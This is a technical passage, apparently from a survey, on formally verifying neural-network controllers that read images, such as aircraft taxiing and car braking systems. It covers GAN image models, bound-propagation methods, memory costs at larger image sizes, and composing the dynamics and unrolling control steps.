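$$L_Q = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(o, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - Q(\hat P(x, z), x)\big)\big],$$

$$L_{\hat P} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - Q(\hat P(x, z), x)\big)\big].$$

The first average in $L_Q$ runs over the training images and their states, and the other averages run over states and random latent values. Training lowers $L_Q$ by adjusting only the discriminator's weights, and $L_{\hat P}$ by adjusting only the generator's.

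If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for camera images and 0.2 for generated ones, then $L_Q = -\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.33$. If the generated images improve until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, $L_Q$ rises to 1.39 and the generator's loss falls from −0.22 to −0.69. Camera images do not appear in the generator's loss and influence it only through the discriminator.

A simpler approach, comparing each generated image pixel by pixel with a camera image from the same state, would produce blurred images. The random latent values carry no information about which camera image the comparison will use, so the generator could do no better than output the average of all the images at that state, in which dashes and gaps blur into a continuous grey line. A discriminator can easily reject such an image because nothing like it occurs in the training data.

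The theoretical solution is weak evidence of how good a particular generator is, because real networks and their training data are limited. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator. The grid they later used for the proof has 16,384 cells, so there was less than one training image per cell on average. The generator had to learn how images vary at a single state mostly from images of nearby states.

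### Distilling the generator into a smaller network

Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN), a standard architecture for producing images. They then replaced its generator with a plain ReLU network to make verification tractable. The ReLU network has four hidden layers of 256 units each.

Training the small network adversarially, without the DCGAN, led to mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of image regardless of its random inputs. When this happens in a conditional GAN, changing the latent variables has little effect on the image.

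Mode collapse is a particular problem for verification because it makes proofs easier. If the generator produces nearly the same image every time for a given state, the range of steering commands at that state is narrow, and more cells are verified as safe. The proof is correct for the generator, but it covers few of the images that the camera could record. Loose bounds, by contrast, never make a system look safer than it is.

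The solution was distillation, which here means training a small network to reproduce the images produced by the DCGAN's generator from the same state and latent variables. This is supervised learning with no discriminator. Each combination of latent values has its own target image, so a small network that did not use the latent variables would match the targets poorly. The DCGAN can also supply targets for states and latent values that were not in the original data.

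The small network copies the DCGAN imperfectly. The proof concerns only the small network, so copying errors cannot make it unsound. They matter only because they may make the generated images less like the camera's.

### Shrinking the image to 128 pixels

The biggest simplification was reducing each image from 216,000 numbers (200×360 pixels in colour) to the 128 that the controller takes as input. Julian and colleagues crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resize the rest to 128×256 grey pixels and divide it into 128 boxes of 16×16 pixels. Each box's value is the average of its 16 brightest pixels. They then shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5, which reduces the effect of overall brightness.

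Averaging only the brightest pixels keeps the painted lines visible. A white line one pixel wide that runs straight through a box covers 16 of its 256 pixels. A plain average would reduce the line's contrast with the tarmac to a sixteenth, but the average of the 16 brightest pixels preserves that contrast in full.

The vehicle's controller also uses these small images, so the proof works at the controller's real input resolution. Julian and colleagues chose the design partly because a smaller network is quicker to verify, and they used as few ReLUs as they could while keeping the estimates accurate. The controller has 32 ReLUs, with 16 in a convolutional layer and eight in each of two further layers. In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about 1 m. So 128 pixels are enough to follow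 white lines on dark tarmac, but a task that depends on finer detail would need more.

The generator ends with a linear layer and the controller begins with one, so a single matrix can replace both layers when the networks are joined. This matrix maps the generator's last 256 units directly to the controller's first 16, without computing the pixels. The joined network in the VNN-COMP test set appears to use this shortcut, because its roughly 203,000 parameters match layers of 256, 256, 256, 256, 16, 8, 8 and 2 units. The shortcut doesn't work if the generator applies a nonlinear function to its pixels. This rules it out for the generators that Cai and colleagues later trained for the braking car, which end with a hyperbolic tangent.

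### Computing the bounds

The grid covers positions from −11 to 11 m and heading errors from −30° to 30°. Each axis has 128 divisions, so a cell is about 0.17 m by 0.47°. Finding the smallest and largest steering angles for every cell, over the whole range of latent values, requires solving about 33,000 optimisation problems.

Katz and colleagues solved them with DeepZ, a method that passes zonotopes through a network in the way described earlier, inside a branch-and-bound search over the four inputs. Strong, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *ZoPE*, explain an optimiser of this kind in detail. To find the largest steering angle, it starts with a box of inputs and computes a zonotope that contains all the network's outputs for that box. The steering angle is a linear function $a \cdot y$ of the network's two outputs, and its maximum over a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_i$ has a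 simple formula:

$$\max\, a \cdot y = a \cdot c + \sum_i |a \cdot g_i|.$$

This gives an upper bound without solving a linear program. The optimiser also runs the network at the centre of the box to get a steering angle that the controller actually produces. If the two values are too far apart, it halves the box along its longest side and repeats, always continuing with the box that has the highest upper bound. It can ignore a box once its upper bound falls below an angle already found.

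With four inputs, it works well to spend little time on each bound and split frequently. On a set of optimisation problems from the taxiing study, Strong and colleagues measured an 85-fold speedup over a method based on mixed-integer programming, though that method solves for the optimum more exactly.

Monotonic analysis then turns the bounds on the steering angle into a box of possible next states. It works here because, over the range of angles on the grid, a larger heading error always means a larger next position, and a larger steering angle always means a larger next heading error.

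For the cell with positions from 4.98 to 5.16 m and heading errors from 0° to 0.47°, the optimiser might prove that the steering angle lies between −4.5° and −3.3°. The controller holds its command for one second, or 20 steps of the dynamics. The position would then be between 4.80 and 5.06 m and the heading error between −4.51° and −2.83°. This box overlaps 12 cells, many of which may be unreachable for the same reasons as in the braking example. Cai and colleagues later reduced this loss of precision.

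Katz and colleagues also restricted both latent variables to $[-0.8, 0.8]$ for the proof, because the generator produced images with visible artefacts towards the ends of their original range. A sound verifier has to account for every image in the set, so a single unrealistic one can make a cell unprovable by producing an extreme steering angle, whereas an occasional bad image would hardly affect the results of random testing. However, the restriction also removes any realistic images that the generator produces only outside that range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* describes a basic conflict between latent variables, which exist to make images diverse, and verification, which benefits from a small set. Some later image models omit latent variables for this reason.

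### Staying on the runway and returning to the centre

The first property is that the aircraft stays on the runway. Katz and colleagues worked backward from the unsafe cells and found a region of starting states from which the aircraft never leaves the runway.

That region cannot include every state on the runway. If an aircraft is 9.9 m to one side of the centreline with its nose pointing 10° outward, the control rule gives a steering angle of −11.7°, even if the network estimates both numbers perfectly. The aircraft then moves nearly 0.4 m further out before its nose is straight and crosses the edge of the runway. The cell containing this state is therefore unsafe, however good the bounds are.

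The second property is that the aircraft ends up near the centreline. To check it, the calculation worked forward from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank towards the centre and stopped changing within 16 seconds. If every cell in a set leads only to cells in the same set, an aircraft inside it can never leave, so the 16-second calculation gives a guarantee with no time limit. Cai and colleagues reran the method as a baseline and reported that the set stopped changing at 22 seconds instead, with 661 cells remaining, or about 4% of the grid.

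The aircraft can leave the runway before it converges. The starting set for the second property includes the aircraft at 9.9 m with its nose pointing outward, and from there it briefly leaves the runway before returning.

### The exact statement

Let $F(x, \phi)$ be the state one second after $x$ when the steering angle is $\phi$, and let $S$ be the region of safe starting states. For the first property, the theorem covers every start $x_0 \in S$ and every sequence of latent values $z_0, z_1, \dots$ in $[-0.8, 0.8]^2$. It states that if

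$$x_{k+1} = F\big(x_k,\; C(\hat P(x_k, z_k))\big) \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

then $|p_k| \le 10$ m for all $k$. In other words, the aircraft stays on the runway provided that every image the controller receives is one that this particular generator can produce for the aircraft's current state. The theorem involves no probabilities. It holds for every sequence of such images, however unlikely, and does not cover a run in which even one image falls outside the set. Retraining the generator changes the set and requires a new proof.

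The generator's four inputs can produce only a very small part of the 128-dimensional space of possible images, so a camera image will almost never match a generated one exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore also report a recall metric, which measures how closely the generator can reproduce real images. Small differences may still matter. Julian and colleagues steered their aircraft off the taxiway in 26 control steps by changing each pixel by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem does not rule out such a failure, because the generator may be unable to produce the altered images.

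Strong and colleagues formulate a way to include such images by adding a set of allowed pixel changes between the generator and the controller. The theorem would then cover every image within a fixed distance of a generated one. But those pixel changes do not shrink when the optimiser splits the four inputs, so it must solve a second optimisation problem, over the controller alone, for every piece. They expect the running time to grow quickly as the allowed changes become larger or the controller more complex.

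## Why does verification get harder as images get larger?

The images in the taxiing and braking systems are much smaller than those from real cameras. Even the larger ones in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* have 96×96 grey pixels, or 9,216 numbers, while one colour frame of high-definition video has more than six million.

With a larger image, the bounds take more time and memory to compute. They can also be looser, in which case the verifier proves fewer cells no matter how long it runs. The joined network doesn't gain any inputs, because it still starts from the state and a few latent variables.

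### Pixels, latent variables and state variables

"High-dimensional" can refer to any of three quantities in this field, and they affect a proof differently.

The number of state variables determines the size of the grid. With 128 divisions per axis, two state variables give 128² = 16,384 cells and four give 128⁴, or about 268 million. At one second per cell, the first grid takes four and a half hours and the second takes eight and a half years. This growth does not depend on the images, and it is the same for a controller that reads the state directly.

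Adding latent variables does not add cells in the grid method because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the method leaves the latent space undivided. It does enlarge the set of images for each cell, and it adds directions to split if the verifier uses input splitting. The number of latent values also grows over time, because the model draws new ones at every step. A braking run of 238 steps with four latent variables involves 952 latent values, though a method that analyses one step at a time handles only four of them together.

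If the image becomes twice as wide and twice as high, the number of pixels quadruples, while the grid and the number of inputs stay the same. The main test systems show how independently the three quantities vary:

| System | Numbers per image | Latent variables | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 128 | 2 | 2 |
| Braking, grey images | 1,024 | 4 | 2 |
| Braking, colour images (Akinwande and colleagues) | 3,072 | 1 | 2 |
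| Systems in *Action-Guided Reachability* | 9,216 | 0 | 2 to 4 |

### What complexity theory predicts

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but this does not mean that the difficulty must grow exponentially with image size, as the logic puzzles mentioned earlier show.

To turn such a puzzle into a network, one can give each true-or-false variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The expression $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ is zero if $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, so requiring the sum of these expressions to be at most zero forces every input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). A condition such as "a or not b or c" fails only when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The term $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of true and false. If the network subtracts all these terms from 1, the result is 1 only when every condition holds. According to Ladner and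 colleagues, the competition's puzzle networks have a single hidden layer, with one neuron per condition and two per variable.

A puzzle with 100 variables thus becomes a network with 100 inputs, and the exponential difficulty comes from the $2^{100}$ ways to set them. The joined networks in this field have between two and six inputs, which limits the number of cases considerably. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of states. $N$ lines cut a plane into at most

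$$1 + N + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pieces. For 1,024 ReLUs this is 524,801, a large number but nothing like $2^{1024}$. With four inputs, the corresponding maximum is about 46 billion, so two extra latent variables can matter far more here than a thousand extra neurons. Later layers cut each piece again. But for a fixed number of layers and inputs, the total grows as a power of the number of neurons and not exponentially.

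NP-completeness therefore does not explain why large images are hard. It also describes only the worst case, and four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 puzzles. But half a million pieces for one layer of one cell is too many in practice, so verifiers of image networks depend on approximate bounds, which take more computation as the image grows.

### What an image layer costs

Suppose the joined network has $n$ inputs, the image has $d$ pixels, and $u$ of the neurons before the image are unstable. If the layers of the image model grow with the image, $u$ usually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

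Interval bound propagation uses two numbers per pixel, or $2d$ in total. Forward linear relaxation uses two lines per pixel, each with $n$ slopes and a constant, which makes $2d(n+1)$ numbers. For a 96×96 image and two inputs, that is 55,296 numbers, or about 0.2 MB. The image model helps most here because it keeps $n$ small. If every pixel could vary freely, $n$ would equal $d$, and the lines would take 170 million numbers.

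A zonotope has one generator for each of the $n$ inputs and one for each of the $u$ unstable neurons. At the image layer, each generator is an image with $d$ entries, so storing the zonotope takes $d(n+u)$ numbers. The image model in *Action-Guided Reachability* has 21,264 ReLUs before its 96×96 image. If a tenth of them were unstable, the generators would take up about 78 MB. Enlarging the same design to 320×320 pixels would multiply both $d$ and $u$ by about 11, raising the memory to nearly 10 GB. If the image model applies a curved function such as a sigmoid to its output, every pixel adds another generator.

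Star sets have the same generators, and they also require linear programs to find the range of each neuron whose sign is uncertain. Each of these neurons can require two programs, each with $n+u$ variables. Doubling the number of pixels roughly doubles both the number of programs and the size of each one.

The backward method, CROWN, can need a separate pass for every nonlinear neuron, and each pass goes through layers that also grow with the image. If the number of passes and the work per pass are both proportional to $d$, the total work grows as $d^2$. The joined networks in *Action-Guided Reachability* contain about 40,000 nonlinear neurons, including the pixels, compared with about 1,050 in the taxiing network. A graphics processor can run many passes at once, but it then has to hold all their intermediate results in memory.

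### The matrix between an image and a convolution

A single layer shows the memory problem. In a controller that takes a greyscale image of $s \times s$ pixels, the first layer might be a convolution with 16 channels and stride 2. Each channel slides a small filter over the image two pixels at a time, so its output has half the width and height of the image. The layer therefore has $16 \cdot (s/2)^2 = 4s^2$ neurons.

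To bound all of these neurons in one batch, the backward method uses a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each pixel. The matrix has $4s^2 \times s^2 = 4s^4$ entries. Stored in full, with four bytes per entry, it reaches the following sizes:

| Image | Pixels | Neurons in the convolution | Full matrix | Non-zero entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 17 MB | 0.3 MB |
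| 96×96 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 1.4 GB | 2.4 MB |
| 320×320 | 102,400 | 409,600 | 168 GB | 26 MB |

Doubling the side length of the image makes the full matrix 16 times larger. The largest matrix in the table would take up seven times the memory of the 24 GB graphics processor that most tools used in the 2026 competition. The verifier can process the rows in smaller batches to save memory, but this doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

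The last column shows how to reduce the memory needed. If the filter covers 4×4 pixels, each neuron depends on only 16 pixels, and every other entry in its row is zero. A verifier that stores only this patch for each neuron needs memory proportional to the number of pixels rather than to the square of that number.

The saving can remain worthwhile because patches in a convolutional image model need not soon grow to cover whole layers. The models in *Action-Guided Reachability* start with a 12×12 grid of features and double its resolution three times. Going backward, the resolution halves at each of these layers, so a 4×4 patch of the image depends on only 3×3 positions in each of the 48×48, 24×24 and 12×12 layers. The 48×48 layer has 8 channels, so one neuron of the controller's first layer depends on only 72 of its 18,432 values. Each neuron depends on all the values in the previous layer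 only in the fully connected layers, which are small, with 64 and 32 units.

Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the nnenum team changed how the tool handles convolutions to reduce their memory use.

The method does not work for attention layers, where any part of the image can influence any other, so there are no small patches to exploit. Akinwande and colleagues found that the verification problem for one attention-based generator of 32×32 colour images did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre processor. They could verify much of the system with their own convolutional model, which produces images of the same size. Whether the computation is possible can therefore depend on the architecture, even when the number of pixels is the same.

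### Why a box around the images is so loose

With enough memory, a verifier can compute bounds for a large image, but they may be too loose to prove anything. If the image model has two inputs, for example, the images from one cell lie on a two-dimensional surface, however many pixels they have. A box around that surface has as many dimensions as there are pixels, and the model can produce almost none of the images in it.

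An extreme example makes the loss easy to calculate. Suppose all $d$ pixels always have the same brightness $s$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and a neuron adds up the pixels with alternating signs:

$$y = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + \dots - x_d.$$

The pixels cancel in pairs, so $y$ is always 0. A box stores only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so it allows every pixel with a plus sign to be 1 while every pixel with a minus sign is 0. The computed range is therefore $[-d/2, d/2]$, which is $[-512, 512]$ for a 32×32 image and $[-4608, 4608]$ for a 96×96 image. The example is artificial, but edge-detecting filters also subtract some pixels from others, so image networks compute many such sums.

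Zonotopes, star sets and linear relaxation all give exactly 0 here, because they record that each pixel equals $s$. They are not immune to the problem, however. Let each pixel instead be $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 1)$. The pixels are still identical and $y$ is still 0, but each ReLU is now unstable. A zonotope encloses each one in its own strip and gives it its own new variable $t_i$:

$$x_i = \frac{2s-1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{t_i}{4}, \qquad -1 \le t_i \le 1.$$

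The terms with $s$ cancel, but the terms with $t_i$ do not, because the zonotope lets the $t_i$ vary independently. The computed range is $[-d/4, d/4]$, half as wide as the box's. The approximate star set gives the same range, and so does linear relaxation when the lower lines have slope 1/2. All three methods keep track of how the pixels depend on the state, but not of how the errors they introduce are related to each other.

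Splitting the range of $s$ helps the methods that keep track of $s$ much more than it helps boxes. If the verifier cuts the range at 1/2, every ReLU becomes stable, and the methods that track $s$ give exactly 0 on both halves. Boxes give 0 on the lower half, where all the pixels are black, but still give $[-d/2, d/2]$ on the upper half. To narrow that to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the verifier would have to cut the upper half into $d$ pieces.

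*Action-Guided Reachability* describes a pendulum experiment that fits this pattern. In 400 seconds, a verifier using boxes tried 68,437 cells, splitting them repeatedly, and proved nothing about any of them. A verifier using linear relaxation tried only about 7,500 and settled 77% of the starting set.

Adding pixels does not always loosen the bounds. Suppose we replace each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies and the controller first averages each block. The image has four times as many pixels, but the average of four numbers between $\ell$ and $u$ is also between $\ell$ and $u$, so even boxes give the same bounds as before. The only drawback is the extra memory. The bounds get looser when a network takes differences between many pixels, or when the extra pixels contain finer detail.

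Pixels in a finer image change more abruptly as the vehicle moves. Suppose an image shows 20 m of tarmac from left to right, and a cell of the grid is 0.17 m wide. With 16 columns of pixels, the centreline moves by about a seventh of a pixel across the cell. A pixel at the line's edge then usually brightens steadily, and a straight line describes its brightness well. With 320 columns, the centreline moves by almost three pixels. A pixel at the edge then jumps from black to white partway across the cell, which no straight line can describe well. To make the change as gradual as before, the cell would have to be 20 times narrower. If cells also had to be 20 times narrower in heading, there would be 400 times as many. A finer image can therefore require a larger grid. This reasoning depends on the image model reproducing sharp edges, and nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is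 in practice.

MetaRoom, a competition test set, gives some idea of how small a camera movement must be for boxes to work well. Each of its 100 properties requires a classifier to always recognise the object in view as the camera moves in one direction. The test set encloses all the images from that movement, each made up of 5,376 numbers, in a box with a separate range for each pixel. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 93 of the properties and found violations of 6. But the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, whereas a cell in the braking grid covers 0.6 m.

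### Measurements on 96×96 images

*Action-Guided Reachability* contains the most direct measurements of how much computation verification takes and how loose the computed sets are. The experiments use four systems: a cart balancing a pole, an underpowered car climbing a hill, a pendulum, and a car braking behind a stationary one. The image model and controller have the same design in all four, apart from some output functions. The image model has no latent variables.

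For each system, the team chose ten boxes of starting states with sides of 1%, 3% or 10% of the full range, and computed the reachable sets over 20 steps without splitting. They then calculated the smallest and largest margin by which any run inside those sets could satisfy or violate the safety property. For the braking car, the property is that it must stop within 3.5 m of the obstacle without hitting it, so the margin is in metres. A narrower interval between the two margins means tighter bounds. If the interval contains zero, the result is inconclusive unless both margins count as satisfying the property.

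The team computed the command bounds in four ways and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average interval width for each system.

| Method | Cart and pole | Hill climb | Pendulum | Braking | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.695 | 0.315 | 1.533 | 1.960 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Linear relaxation, forward then backward | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.847 | 0.624 | 0.8–1.9 |
| Linear relaxation, fully backward (CROWN) | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.545 | 0.231 | 53–98 |
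| Approximate star sets (StarV) | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.571 | 0.205 | 149–894 |

The forward-then-backward method needs no backward pass for each pixel. On the cart and pole, it is 53 times tighter than boxes and almost as tight as the two slow methods, but on the braking car its interval is about three times as wide as CROWN's or StarV's. The widths vary greatly from one starting box to another, so the small differences between CROWN and StarV do not mean much.

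The differences in time are far more consistent. CROWN takes 53 to 70 times as long as the forward-then-backward method, as expected of a method that needs a pass for each of tens of thousands of neurons. At the times in the table, running one braking analysis for each cell of a 10,000-cell grid, without parallel computing, would take about 20 minutes with boxes, five hours with forward-then-backward relaxation, 11 days with CROWN and 17 days with StarV. The extra tightness would have to save a great many splits to justify the added time. The team chose the forward-then-backward method for its other experiments.

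A second experiment estimates how much of the looseness comes from the images. For each starting box, the team compared three sequences of sets:

- The *true* sets enclose 4,096 simulated runs.
- The *dynamics-only* sets use the smallest and largest commands found on a dense grid of sampled states, so that only the equations of motion add overapproximation.
- The *full* sets use bounds from linear relaxation for the image model and controller as well.

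If $W$ is the average width of each sequence, the share of the overapproximation due to vision is

$$\eta = \frac{W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{dynamics}}}{W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{true}}}.$$

Suppose the true sets have width 1, the dynamics-only sets have width 1.2, and the full sets have width 2. The full sets are then too wide by 1, and vision accounts for 0.8 of that excess, or 80%.

Depending on the system, vision accounted for 36% to 62% of the excess on the smallest boxes, 68% to 92% on the middle size, and 83% to 96% on the largest. This fits the reasoning about thin sets. The images hardly change within a very small box, so straight lines describe them almost perfectly, but many pixels and neurons switch on or off within a larger one.

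Each of these percentages is an average over only three or four boxes, and the 62% for the braking car has a standard deviation of 35 points. The calculation also counts some of the dynamics' error as vision error, because loose command bounds widen the set of states, and the equations of motion add more overapproximation to a wide set than to a narrow one. "Vision" here means the image model and the controller together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pixels from that of the layers on either side. The results are still a good reason to work on the networks before the dynamics, at least when the cells are large.

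### Has anyone varied only the image size?

All of those measurements use one image size. Measuring the effect of additional pixels would require changing the resolution while keeping everything else as similar as possible. No published experiment appears to do this for a closed loop, although several comparisons come close.

The nearest benchmark is a set of image generators in VNN-COMP. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) includes it, and according to Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues, it was still in use in 2025 and 2026. A conditional GAN generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, with four latent variables for the surroundings, and its discriminator estimates the distance from that image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The set includes 32×32 and 64×64 images,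 and both convolutional networks and transformers.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 violations. PyRAT settled 19. The three star-set tools, NNV, nnenum and n2v, found some violations but proved nothing. CORA, which uses zonotopes, also proved nothing. These results do not isolate the effect of image size, because the published totals combine the two image sizes and the networks also differ in architecture, ranging from 500,000 to 68 million parameters.

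The same competition includes the taxiing network, whose generator produces images of 128 pixels. NNV, nnenum and CORA each solved every instance for this network, proving 59 properties and finding the one violation. The same three tools could not prove any property of the generators with at least eight times as many pixels. This fits the idea that image size is the obstacle, but the taxiing network is also much smaller and simpler, and its properties are different.

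Results on the two closed-loop systems don't isolate the effect of image size, because other factors changed with it. Cai and colleagues report that the grid method of Katz and colleagues, which works for taxiing, cannot prove any state safe in a braking system whose images have 24 times as many values. The braking system also has different dynamics and much more complex networks. Akinwande and colleagues needed about 160 hours of processor time to settle the first 80% of the braking grid with grey images, and 550 hours with colour images, which have three times as many values. But they also changed the image model, the perception head and the number of latent variables.

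Even with a large number of pixels, a proof is still possible when the set of images is suitable. In one VNN-COMP test set, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for an image classifier with 150,528 input values and 138 million parameters. In another, it proved 66 of 72 properties for an object detector that produces 21,125 numbers from each image. Both test sets concern pixel changes around a given image, not everything a camera might record across a range of states.

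Segmentation networks resemble generators in that their output grows with the image, because they label every pixel. NNV can pass star sets through such networks, but for larger networks and images its developers use sampling, which does not give a proof. This work, too, has concentrated on robustness to changes in a given image, so it does not show how doubling the camera's resolution would affect a closed-loop proof.

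## What is gained by joining image model, controller and dynamics into one network?

Katz and colleagues joined the image model to the controller but left the equations of motion outside the network. Their method therefore loses precision when it combines a range of commands with a range of states, and again when it rounds the result outward to whole cells. Cai and colleagues call the first loss one-step error and the second multi-step error. They reduce one-step error mainly by composition, which adds the dynamics to the joined network, and multi-step error by unrolling, which chains several steps of the control loop together.

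### One-step and multi-step error

A system with a single state variable shows how one-step error arises. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, let the controller output $u = x$, and let the next state be $x' = x - u$. The next state is then always 0. The grid method first computes that $u$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and then applies the dynamics to the ranges of $x$ and $u$, which gives $[-1, 1]$. To reach −1, the system would have to be in state 0 while receiving the command for state 1. A verifier that bounds $x - u$ as one expression avoids this error because it substitutes $x$ for $u$, so the terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

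Steering produces the same kind of cancellation, because the command opposes the error that caused it. Take the taxiing cell from 4.98 to 5.16 m and from 0° to 0.47°, and suppose the network estimates both numbers perfectly. The steering angle then lies between −4.03° and −3.69°. Holding an angle this small for one second changes the heading error by almost exactly the same number of degrees, so separate ranges put the next heading error between −4.03° and −3.22°. Substituting the control rule first gives

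$$\theta' \approx \theta - 0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta = 0.56\,\theta - 0.74\,p,$$

which ranges only from −3.82° to −3.42°. The interval is half as wide, with no change to the network or the cell.

Multi-step error comes from the grid. In the braking system, each cell is 0.6 m wide, but a car moving at 0.3 m/s travels only 0.015 m in one 0.05 s step. A car at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle therefore crosses just into the next cell. The method then treats that whole cell as reachable, including the edge 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. Each further step adds another 0.6 m in the same way. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set has covered the full 60 m, as if the car were moving at 12 m/s. By contrast, the modelled car stops within three steps and 3 cm, even if the network never brakes.

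Rounding also affects the speed. Without braking, the car loses about 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the 0.3 m/s that a cell spans. Part of the set therefore stays in the slowest row of cells, and rounding outward restores that part's top speed to 0.3 m/s, so in the computed sets the car never comes to rest.

The two errors also make each other worse. A looser set overlaps more cells, and each extra cell adds its own range of commands. In a small example from Cai and colleagues, the true set after two steps covers less area than three cells, but the grid method marks nine.

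### The dynamics as a final layer

The simpler form of composition appends the equations of motion to the network as one more layer. For the braking car, this is an ordinary linear layer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d_{k+1} \\ v_{k+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\Delta t & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -a_1 \Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_k \\ v_k \\ u_k \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ a_0 \Delta t \end{pmatrix}.$$

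The joined network outputs the next distance and speed instead of a braking command. A verifier that uses linear relaxation can carry the terms in $d_k$ and $v_k$ back to the input along with the terms in $u_k$, and cancel any that offset each other.

This form failed on the aircraft, whose dynamics contain the tangent of the steering angle. α,β-CROWN supports the tangent function, but the tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. If the verifier's first, loose interval for the angle extends past 90°, the only sound bound on the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues' verification failed in the first round of refinement because it produced such a bound.

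The aircraft itself never steers close to 90°. With perfect estimates, the largest steering angle on the grid is about 21°. For the angle to reach 90° with an estimated heading error of zero, the estimated position would have to be about 122 m from the centreline, and the grid ends at 11 m. So the problem came from the verifier's early bounds. A hard limit on the steering angle, like the clamp that keeps the braking command between 0 and 1, would have kept the interval finite. The aircraft's controller would then need the same limit, unless a separate proof showed that the limit never takes effect.

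Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, develop this kind of composition for controllers that read the state directly. They enclose each nonlinear function in the dynamics between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then simplify these to a single pair of planes over a box of states. This is the form linear relaxation needs, so the dynamics can join the neurons in one computational graph. Branch and bound can then split either a neuron or the range of a state variable partway through a run. Splitting a state variable's range tightens the bounds on every nonlinear function that depends on it.

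### Exact star sets and conservative linearisation

For the aircraft, Cai and colleagues used a second form of composition, in which nnenum passes a cell and the full range of latent values exactly through the joined ReLU network. The result is a union of star sets. Within each star, the steering angle is a linear function of the position, the heading error and the latent variables, so the analysis preserves how the command depends on the state.

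The sine and tangent in the dynamics would bend these stars into shapes that no star set can represent. Conservative linearisation, a technique from the analysis of nonlinear control systems, replaces each curve by its tangent line at a point near the centre of the star and adds an interval that covers the difference. For the sine, this gives

$$\sin\theta = \sin\theta^* + \cos\theta^*\,(\theta - \theta^*) + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max|\sin\theta|\;(\theta - \theta^*)^2,$$

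where $\theta^*$ is the chosen point. The linear part only moves and stretches the star, and the interval for $r$ adds a little width.

The added width is tiny when the sets are small. If the heading error varies by no more than one cell (0.47°), $r$ shifts the aircraft's position by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre per 0.05 s update, anywhere on the grid. The tangent is not a problem either, because exact analysis gives the true range of steering angles rather than a loose first estimate.

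Star sets also reduce the loss from rounding. The reachable states usually form a slanted shape, and a box around that shape covers corners the aircraft cannot reach. A star set follows the slant, so the method can check whether each cell actually overlaps the shape. In the small illustration above, two-step unrolling with boxes reduces the nine marked cells to four, and star sets reduce them to three.

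Exact analysis requires a moderately sized network with only ReLU activations. The braking system has eight convolutional layers and a hyperbolic tangent at the end of its image generator, so Cai and colleagues used the layer form there. This was easy because the system's dynamics are linear. Each form worked on the system that suited it, but a large image network controlling a vehicle with tangents in its equations of motion would be too large for exact analysis and could produce the infinite bound with the layer form.

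### Unrolling several steps

Write one full turn of the surrogate loop as $G(x, z) = D(x, C(\hat P(x, z)))$. Two turns are then

$$x_{k+2} = G\big(G(x_k, z_k),\; z_{k+1}\big),$$

which is again a single function, with two copies of the image model, the controller and the dynamics. A verifier can bound it from beginning to end without rounding the state in the middle to the grid.

In principle, one could unroll the whole run and never round at all. For the braking car this would take 238 copies of the networks, with all 952 latent values of a full run as inputs. Cai and colleagues therefore unroll a small number of steps $m$, round to the grid, and repeat:

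1. Cover the starting states with cells and call this set $C_0$.
2. For each $i$ from 1 to $m$, use the network with $i$ copies to compute the states the vehicle can reach from $C_k$ in $i$ steps, and round them outward to a set of cells $C_{k+i}$.
3. Add all of these cells to the record of reachable cells.
4. Continue from $C_{k+m}$, and stop when this set equals $C_k$ or the time limit is up.

The calculation continues only from $C_{k+m}$, but the sets in between are still needed because safety has to hold at every step. The earlier example aircraft, which starts 9.9 m from the centreline with its nose 10° outward, leaves the runway even with perfect estimates. It is at about 10.3 m after one second and back on the runway at about 9.8 m after two. With $m = 2$, a method that computed only $C_2$, $C_4$ and so on would miss the excursion and could declare the run safe. Even computing a set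 at every control step can miss smaller excursions between steps. An aircraft at 9.95 m with its nose 4° outward drifts about 3 cm over the edge and returns within one second.

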